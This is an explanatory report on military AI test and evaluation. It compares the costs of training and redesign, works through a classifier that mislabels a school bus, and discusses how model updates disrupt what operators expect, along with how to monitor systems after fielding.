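A programme can make the same comparison between a design change and a course. Over the life of the system, the design change is the better buy if

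D + H_D < c × n × r + H_T

D is the one-off cost of the design change, including tests of the new version. For training, c is the cost of one session for one operator, n is the number of operators, and r is the number of sessions each post needs over the system's life. H_D and H_T are the expected harm from the gap that remains after the design change and after training, respectively. They should include any harm the fix itself causes, such as correct identifications that operators no longer receive or no longer believe.

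Suppose a software change costs $2 million, and the alternative is a half-day training session that costs $500 per operator. If 400 operators need the session twice a year, training costs $400,000 a year, or $4 million over the system's ten-year service life. If both fixes leave the same residual harm, the software change pays for itself after five years. If half the operators leave each year and each replacement needs one extra session, turnover adds $100,000 a year to the cost of training, and the break-even falls to four years.

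With only 40 operators and no turnover, training costs $400,000 over the ten years. The design change is then worth buying only if it prevents at least $1.6 million more harm than training does. Training therefore tends to suit a specialised system with a small, stable crew, while a design change tends to suit a system used across the force.

By the same arithmetic, training is worth adding to a design change if the sessions cost less than the further harm they prevent. Many programmes could add one lesson to an existing course for much less than $500 per person, so some training alongside a redesign is often easy to justify.

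The formula can favour a cheap training course even when a design change would save a life, so the programme should first reject any option that leaves an unacceptable risk and compare costs only among the rest. The harm estimates are also much less certain than the costs, and a manager who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting them. Testers can limit this by publishing the range of harm values for which each option comes out best.

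### Criteria for the choice

The seven criteria below are a synthesis of the order of precedence, the planning research, and the experiments and accidents described earlier. No official document sets them out.

| Criterion | Favours training | Favours design |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The worst credible result is lost time or minor damage | Someone could die or suffer a serious injury |
| Time to recover | Trained operators can finish the check in time, under a normal workload | The harm comes before they can finish |
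| Stating and seeing the failure | Instructors can state the rule in a sentence or two, and operators can see when it applies | There is no short rule, or bad outputs look like good ones |
| Operators | Few people, who stay in the job | Many people, or rapid turnover |
| Rate of system change | The system's weak points stay the same between courses | Updates keep moving the weak points, and a check outside the model would still work |
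| Redesign | The programme can't change the relevant part, or would lose too much capability | The change is feasible and its side effects are small |
| Evidence | Trained operators predict and act better on new cases | Operators do so with the new design, under a realistic workload |

A single row can rule an option out, so the choice shouldn't depend on adding up the rows in each column. If operators can't finish a check in time, training fails even if it is cheap and the crew is stable. If they can't see the cue, engineers have to put it on the screen before training can help. A programme with no right to alter a commercial model can't plan on retraining it. When the consequences of an error are severe, training can be part of the fix but not all of it.

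The break-even calculation compares the fixes that pass these tests, using the number of operators, their turnover and the cost of redesign. How much to trust the result depends on the last criterion, the evidence that each fix works. A training course that has raised representative operators' scores is a better choice than a display that exists only as a drawing, even though design fixes generally rank above training.

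Frequent software updates make training go out of date, but they also give engineers an easy chance to fix the design. A permanent workaround is harder to justify in a programme that releases software every month than in one whose next release is three years away.

The accidents provide a rough check on the criteria. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little time and no visible sign that the label was wrong, so the criteria favour a design fix. They also favour one for the McCain's bridge, where the controls made it hard to see which console was steering. After the first 737 MAX crash, the immediate remedy was to remind pilots of a procedure, which is step 5 alone for a Catastrophic hazard. But anyone who wrote criteria after reading about these accidents would make them fit, so the agreement is weak support. Applying the criteria to new gaps and recording how the remedies turn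 out would be a much better test.

### The classifier that can't say "I don't know"

The school bus gap is too severe for training alone, because people could die. Time is less of a problem, since operators can often watch a vehicle for several minutes before anyone fires. Instructors can explain the failure in one sentence, but operators can't see it when it happens. Developers could add a threshold that produces an "unknown" label without changing the network. The criteria therefore favour a design change along with training.

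The next step is to check that with numbers, which are all invented here. Suppose the classifier gives a military-target label to 200 vehicles a year that fit none of its labels. Operators treat 60% of those labels as identifications. In 10% of those cases, they request a strike because of the label, and in 5% of those requests nobody catches the error. That gives 0.6 wrong strikes a year, or six over ten years.

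Training teaches operators that every label is a guess. After it, they treat only 15% of the wrong labels as identifications, allowing for forgetting and turnover. The training costs $200 per operator per session, or $1.2 million for 300 operators trained twice a year for ten years.

Adding the threshold so that the classifier can abstain costs $1.5 million and withholds the label on 160 of the 200 vehicles. But operators who see "unknown" on the screen every day conclude that the classifier flags every uncertain case, so they treat 90% of the remaining wrong labels as identifications.

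| | No fix | Training | Abstention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong military labels a year | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Share taken as identifications | 60% | 15% | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong strikes in ten years | 6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Cost over ten years | None | $1.2 million | $1.5 million | $2.7 million |

Training alone works slightly better than abstention alone and costs less, the reverse of what the order of precedence suggests. This is because abstention raises operators' trust in the remaining labels from 60% to 90%. If trust stayed at 60%, abstention would leave 1.2 wrong strikes and beat training. If forgetting raised the trained operators' figure from 15% to 30%, training would leave three wrong strikes. A prediction test can measure both percentages, and a team should run one before choosing between training alone and abstention alone.

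Using both training and design fixes is the safest option under all these assumptions. It costs $1.5 million more than training alone and prevents 1.1 wrong strikes, or about $1.4 million per strike prevented. Few commanders would consider that too much to prevent a strike that could kill a busload of children.

Besides money, the comparison should include delays in striking real targets. Suppose the threshold also withholds 1,000 correct labels a year. Operators could identify those vehicles by eye in about 33 hours a year, at two minutes each, which is manageable. But if one in 1,000 of those delays let a real missile launcher escape, ten would escape over ten years. Commanders would have to weigh those escapes against the wrong strikes prevented, and might ask for a lower threshold.

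Even with both fixes, an expected 0.4 wrong strikes over ten years means about a one-in-three chance of at least one. The programme could add the block from step 3, which prevents firing until a second sensor has identified the vehicle. If this cut the share of uncaught errors from 5% to 1%, the chance of a wrong strike would fall to about 8%. That is still far above one in a million, so under the safety standard an official would have to accept a Serious risk or keep the labels out of targeting.

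The example also shows why training and abstention shouldn't be separate projects. Once the threshold is added, instructors can no longer teach that the system never indicates uncertainty. They need to teach that it sometimes does, and that the remaining labels can still be wrong.

### Restrictions while the fix is on its way

Suppose the threshold takes 18 months to build and test. Without any other measure, the expected number of wrong strikes in that time would be 0.9. Commanders could, in an afternoon, order operators not to use labels for targeting on civilian roads, where, say, 90% of the unfamiliar vehicles appear. If everyone obeyed, the expected number would fall to 0.09. If operators forgot or ignored the rule one time in ten, it would be about 0.17, which is still a large improvement.

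An order like this is a procedure, so it belongs to step 5. Like training, it works only while people remember it. Software that hides the labels on mapped civilian roads would be a stronger fix, provided the maps are right.

A restriction can also do more harm than the gap it covers, as the Air Force's ban on Patriot firing could have done if more missiles had come. The order imposing it should therefore state what capability the unit loses, who is responsible for the lasting fix, and when the restriction ends or comes up for review, because a temporary restriction without a date tends to become the permanent fix.

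The safety standard lets officials set such limits by assessing and accepting risk for a particular event, such as a test or a first fielding, and a particular version of the hardware and software. To meet an urgent mission need without making a temporary risk permanent, a programme could ask officials to accept the risk of the restricted classifier for one six-month deployment. It would then have to make its case again.

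### Who decides and who pays

Test teams recommend remedies, but the programme manager normally chooses among them. If a risk remains, an official with the right authority must accept it before the system exposes anyone to it. For Serious and High risks, the Department of Defense standard also requires a user representative of equal rank to that official to agree. This gives future operators a say through their representative, but only if the mental model gap has been entered in the hazard tracking system. A gap filed as a "training issue" may never reach the representative.

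Training and design fixes are paid for from different budgets, which can distort the choice between them. Jennifer McCullough, a human systems integration specialist at Marine Corps Systems Command, explains in the Marine Corps Gazette (2022) that a service pays for staffing and training throughout a system's life but pays for human factors engineering mainly during acquisition. For example, a programme manager who refuses a $2 million redesign protects this year's budget, even if units then spend $4 million on courses. McCullough argues that neglecting the user moves risk from the programme office to the individual Marine.

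Commercial products make this worse, because the programme has little influence over their design. It may buy one as a "black box", find that it doesn't fit, and cover the problems with training, which makes the product look cheaper than it is. McCullough recommends counting what was left out before choosing a product: the selection, training and support that people will need to make the whole system work, and the performance lost through any mismatch between people and equipment. These are the training and residual-harm terms of the break-even, and a programme that works them out before signing the contract can still choose another product.

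Whoever recommends training should name the organisation that will deliver it and get its agreement. Otherwise the problem may stay unsolved, as most of Patriot's "training issues" did.

### Testing again after either fix

The safety standard requires programmes to verify that they have put each measure in place and to validate that it works. An attendance list from the briefing verifies the training, and a software check that "unknown" appears below the threshold verifies the design, but neither shows that operators now predict the classifier better.

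To check whether a fix works, testers should repeat the prediction test with representative operators and new clips, since people may remember the old ones. The clips should include vehicles that get past the threshold. They should also include ordinary vehicles that the classifier labels well, to find out whether training has made operators doubt every label. Then a simulated mission can show whether better predictions lead to better decisions.

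Ideally, testers would assign operators at random to training, abstention, both or neither. About 15 to 20 operators per group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 15% in the share who answer a single question wrongly. Distinguishing 15% from 20% would take roughly 900 per group, which no programme could supply. That small difference matters little in the classifier example, because most of the benefit of adding abstention comes from the fall in wrong labels from 200 to 40. Engineers can measure that fall on recorded footage, without any operators.

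## How long does a fix last?

A retest shows only that a fix works for one version of the software, with one group of operators doing one job. After fielding, engineers update the software, operators form habits or leave, and units find new uses for the system. Any of these changes can reopen the gap.

### When a more accurate update does harm

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the system on those patients.

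The researchers tested this with the Marvin game. Players judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new version failed only on objects the old one had also got wrong. For example, it might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares afterwards. For others, it began to fail on objects it used to get right.

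Players given a more accurate version of Marvin did better than players who kept the old one, unless the update introduced new kinds of mistake, in which case they did worse. Those players' results later stabilised as they learned the new pattern, but they had feedback after every round, which operators seldom get.

The same thing could happen with the school bus classifier. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors in 1,000 labels, mostly on half-hidden vehicles, and operators catch 70% of them. An update corrects 75 of those errors but adds 45 new ones on vehicles in plain view, where operators have stopped checking and catch only 10%. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but uncaught errors rise from 30 to 48. The update would reduce uncaught errors only if operators caught more than half of the new errors.

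### Measuring and improving compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

In the classifier example, the old version is right on 900 pictures and the new one still gets 855 of those right, so C is 95%. A score of 100% means the update added no errors.

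The researchers calculated the compatibility score for models that predicted reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They trained the first version of each model on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second version always ranked cases better, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. In the worst case, the new version misjudged 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Few real updates use 25 times as much data, so the usual disruption may be smaller.

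Developers can train for compatibility by changing the loss, the penalty that a model learns to minimise:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance is the ordinary loss counted a second time, only for cases the old version got right. If λ is 1, a mistake on one of those cases adds twice as much to the total loss as the same mistake elsewhere. If λ is 0, the old version has no effect on training.

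Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often make a new model somewhat more compatible with the old one with little loss of performance, though further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the new model copied the weaknesses of a less accurate model.

For the school bus classifier, a programme might do better with a version that is only 92% accurate. If it kept 75 of the old errors and added five new ones, operators with the same habits would miss 27 errors instead of 48.

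The overall score weights all new errors equally, but an error matters more where operators no longer check the system's output. The researchers therefore also define a "locally compatible" update as one that adds no errors in cases where the user trusts the system. Testers can find those cases with a prediction test and calculate the score for them separately.

### Replacing a language model

There is much less evidence about what happens to users' expectations when one language model replaces another. The classifier experiments suggest that a better model could still fail on tasks that operators relied on the old one to do. Its style may also mislead them. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises people's confidence, so operators could trust a new model too much just because it writes more.

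Testers can put the same questions to the old and new models and calculate their compatibility, but they need to run each question several times. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on any run. Comparing two runs of this model would give a compatibility score of about 90%, although nothing had changed. Testers should therefore compare the old model with itself first, and treat the new model as disruptive only if its score is lower than that baseline.

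A programme that buys a commercial model usually can't add a dissonance penalty to the model's training, but it can choose among the available versions and decide which tasks to move to the new version.

The time to decide may be short. In the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth made deployment within 30 days of a model's public release a primary criterion for buying models. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists this "model parity" alongside monthly reporting on how fast the department's leading AI projects deploy. The strategy also calls for measures of usage and mission impact, which the department will use to help decide what to fund. None of these measures would show whether operators can predict a new model's mistakes, and high usage could mean that operators have stopped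 looking for mistakes.

### What experience does to operators

Operators change even if the software stays the same. At first they usually improve, as drivers did in their first six months with adaptive cruise control. But they also settle on a few methods that work and stop exploring, as the airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's study did.

Habits like these make the next update harder to absorb. An operator who consciously remembers that "labels on half-hidden vehicles are often wrong" can replace that rule after a briefing, but one who accepts every clear-looking label without thinking has no rule in mind to replace. Frequent updates could also keep operators' knowledge partly out of date at all times, for example if they need six weeks to learn where a classifier fails and its weak points change every four weeks.

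Using automation can also weaken the skills that a fix depends on. When a classifier shows "unknown", the operator must identify the vehicle by eye. If it labels 190 of the 200 vehicles that pass each day, the operator gets practice on only ten, which are likely to be the hardest. An operator who was good at this when the threshold was new may be much worse two years later, because mental skills fade without practice. A prediction test wouldn't reveal the problem, since the operator may still predict correctly when the classifier will show "unknown". Testers should occasionally switch the labels off in a simulator and compare operators' accuracy with what it was when the system entered service.

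### Distrust that outlasts the repair

Operators can also keep an old expectation after engineers have fixed the problem that caused it. Wong, Chiou and colleagues describe a case in a 2024 paper on human-AI teaming for the US Navy (proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society). Warfighters who received a poorly tested AI prototype distrusted it at once and used it little. Trust and use did not recover over two weeks, despite several software patches.

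The paper takes this from a NATO report that was still awaiting publication, and gives few details. The patches may not have fixed what the warfighters disliked, in which case their distrust was reasonable. Two weeks is also a short time. But there is good reason to expect such distrust to last, because people who stop using a system don't see it improve. An air-defence crew that ignores the adviser's gun recommendations at night may never learn that the gun would have worked.

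A programme that repairs such a system therefore also has to correct the crews' expectations of it. It could run the new version in the background for a few weeks while crews make their own decisions, then show them where the software would have been right or wrong. This adds little to the crews' work, and they don't have to take anyone's word for the improvement. If the new version is wrong as often as the old one, they will be right to keep ignoring it.

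### What to check after fielding

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing calls for evaluation to continue while a system is in service. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment. Test organisations must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. But the monitoring plan does not have to cover changes in the operators, and the manual excludes generative AI, which may change most often.

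Testing operators' expectations year after year is also a fairly new problem. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue that traditional human factors methods need adapting for deployed AI systems that require continued monitoring. A workable programme could consist of prediction probes, retest triggers, field logs and change notices.

To run prediction probes, testers repeat a fixed set of situations from the original prediction test after each update. They can start without operators by running the new software on those situations and rescoring the existing predictions.

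In the earlier example, the classifier failed in five of 20 situations, and the 24 operators wrongly expected success in 60% of their answers about those failures. Suppose an update fixes three of the failures, including most of those that operators had foreseen, and adds one in a situation where 23 of the 24 expected success. Accuracy on the test rises from 75% to 85%. But if testers rescored the operators' answers before anyone used the new version, they might find that 65 of the 72 answers about failures, or 90%, wrongly predicted success.

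Rescoring assumes operators still believe what they believed at the last test, so a sample of current operators should also take the probes, again without feedback. Testers should add some new clips each time, chosen from cases where the two versions disagree, because a fixed set can't reveal failures it doesn't include.

**Retest triggers.** Some changes call for a full retest with simulated missions. The thresholds below are suggestions, and each programme would need to set its own:

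| Trigger | Why the probes are not enough |
|---|---|
| The new version fails where most operators expect success, and the error could kill someone | Testers need to know whether crews would catch the error during a mission |
| The system gets a new sensor, moves to a new region or meets a new enemy tactic | The old clips don't show the new conditions |
| Half the operators have left since the last test | The stored predictions belong to people who no longer use the system |
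| The share of outputs that operators override halves or doubles without an update | The operators, the situations or the input data have changed, and the probes may not show which |
| Operators start using the output for a different decision | The old questions concern a job that the system no longer does |

The software can keep a field log of each output, what the operator did with it, and which version was running. If operators normally override about 40 of 1,000 labels a week and the figure drops to ten after an update, the drop is very unlikely to be chance. Testers should then find out whether the classifier has improved or the operators have stopped checking, because the log can't show which. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues more generally for monitoring operators as well as the AI, and compares this with the cameras that check whether drivers are watching the road.

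Operators also need a quick way to report surprises, such as a button that saves the last minute of video and lets them add a few words about what they expected. These reports will miss errors that look like correct answers. The operator in the school bus example would have had nothing to report until somebody identified the bus, so a unit should also add to the log whatever it later learns about each vehicle.

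A change notice should state where the system now behaves differently and what operators should do about it. A notice such as "Labels on trucks seen from directly above are now often wrong, so ask for a second view" can prevent an error, whereas "Improved model, version 4.2" is useless. The notice should also mention improvements, or operators will keep rejecting output that has become reliable.

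Bansal and colleagues doubt that developers can always write such a notice. An update can change a model's errors in too many places to summarise in terms people understand, and busy experts can't retrain after every release. If testers can't describe the new errors briefly, or if operators who have read the description still predict badly, the programme has a good reason to ask for a more compatible version.

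### How fast should updates come?

Much of this takes little time. If 24 operators each spend 40 minutes on the probes, a monthly update takes 16 hours of their time, or 192 hours a year. Rescoring takes less, and CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a 2024 slide deck, describes tools that run test plans automatically and compare many models on the same cases. Full retests are the main burden because they need crews, simulators and weeks of preparation.

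In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for collecting operators' feedback within days and updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt. This argument has some merit, because operators suffer from an old model's mistakes for as long as testers hold back a better one. An enemy who has learned to fool a classifier can also keep doing so until the classifier changes.

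Supporters of more testing point to what happens when nobody studies how people and machines work together. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, told a conference covered by AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that 36 fighter pilots died in three years while she was serving. She blamed problems in the aircraft's design and interaction with pilots that testing could have found. This is one person's account of older aircraft, but a test of the software alone would miss the kind of fault she describes.

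The choice depends on how likely an update is to do harm and how soon anyone would notice. Testing first is worth the delay if

p × h × T > (1 − p) × b × d

Here p is the chance that the update makes the team worse, h is the extra harm per week if it does, and T is the number of weeks before anyone would notice. On the other side, b is the harm a good update would prevent per week, and d is the delay in weeks. The formula assumes that the test would catch a bad update.

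Suppose a bad update would cause 18 more uncaught errors a week, a good one would prevent ten, and testing takes two weeks. If a bad update would go unnoticed for 12 weeks, testing first is worthwhile when p, the probability that the update is bad, is above about 8%. If field logs would expose a bad update within a week, testing first is worthwhile only when p is above about 53%. Good monitoring therefore makes fast updates safer, so there is more reason to fund it in programmes that aim to update quickly.

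This reasoning works for errors that a unit can recover from. If the first uncaught error could be a strike on a bus, noticing it within a week is too late, so the update should pass the probes and any retest they trigger before anyone uses it for targeting. A programme could release a new language model within 30 days for summarising reports and keep the tested version for targeting. That would be hard to reconcile with the strategy, in which Hegseth also wrote that the department can't work from models that are months old.

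Returning to an earlier version is also an imperfect safeguard, because it brings back that version's errors. Operators who have spent a month learning the newer version's errors will need a notice about the rollback too.
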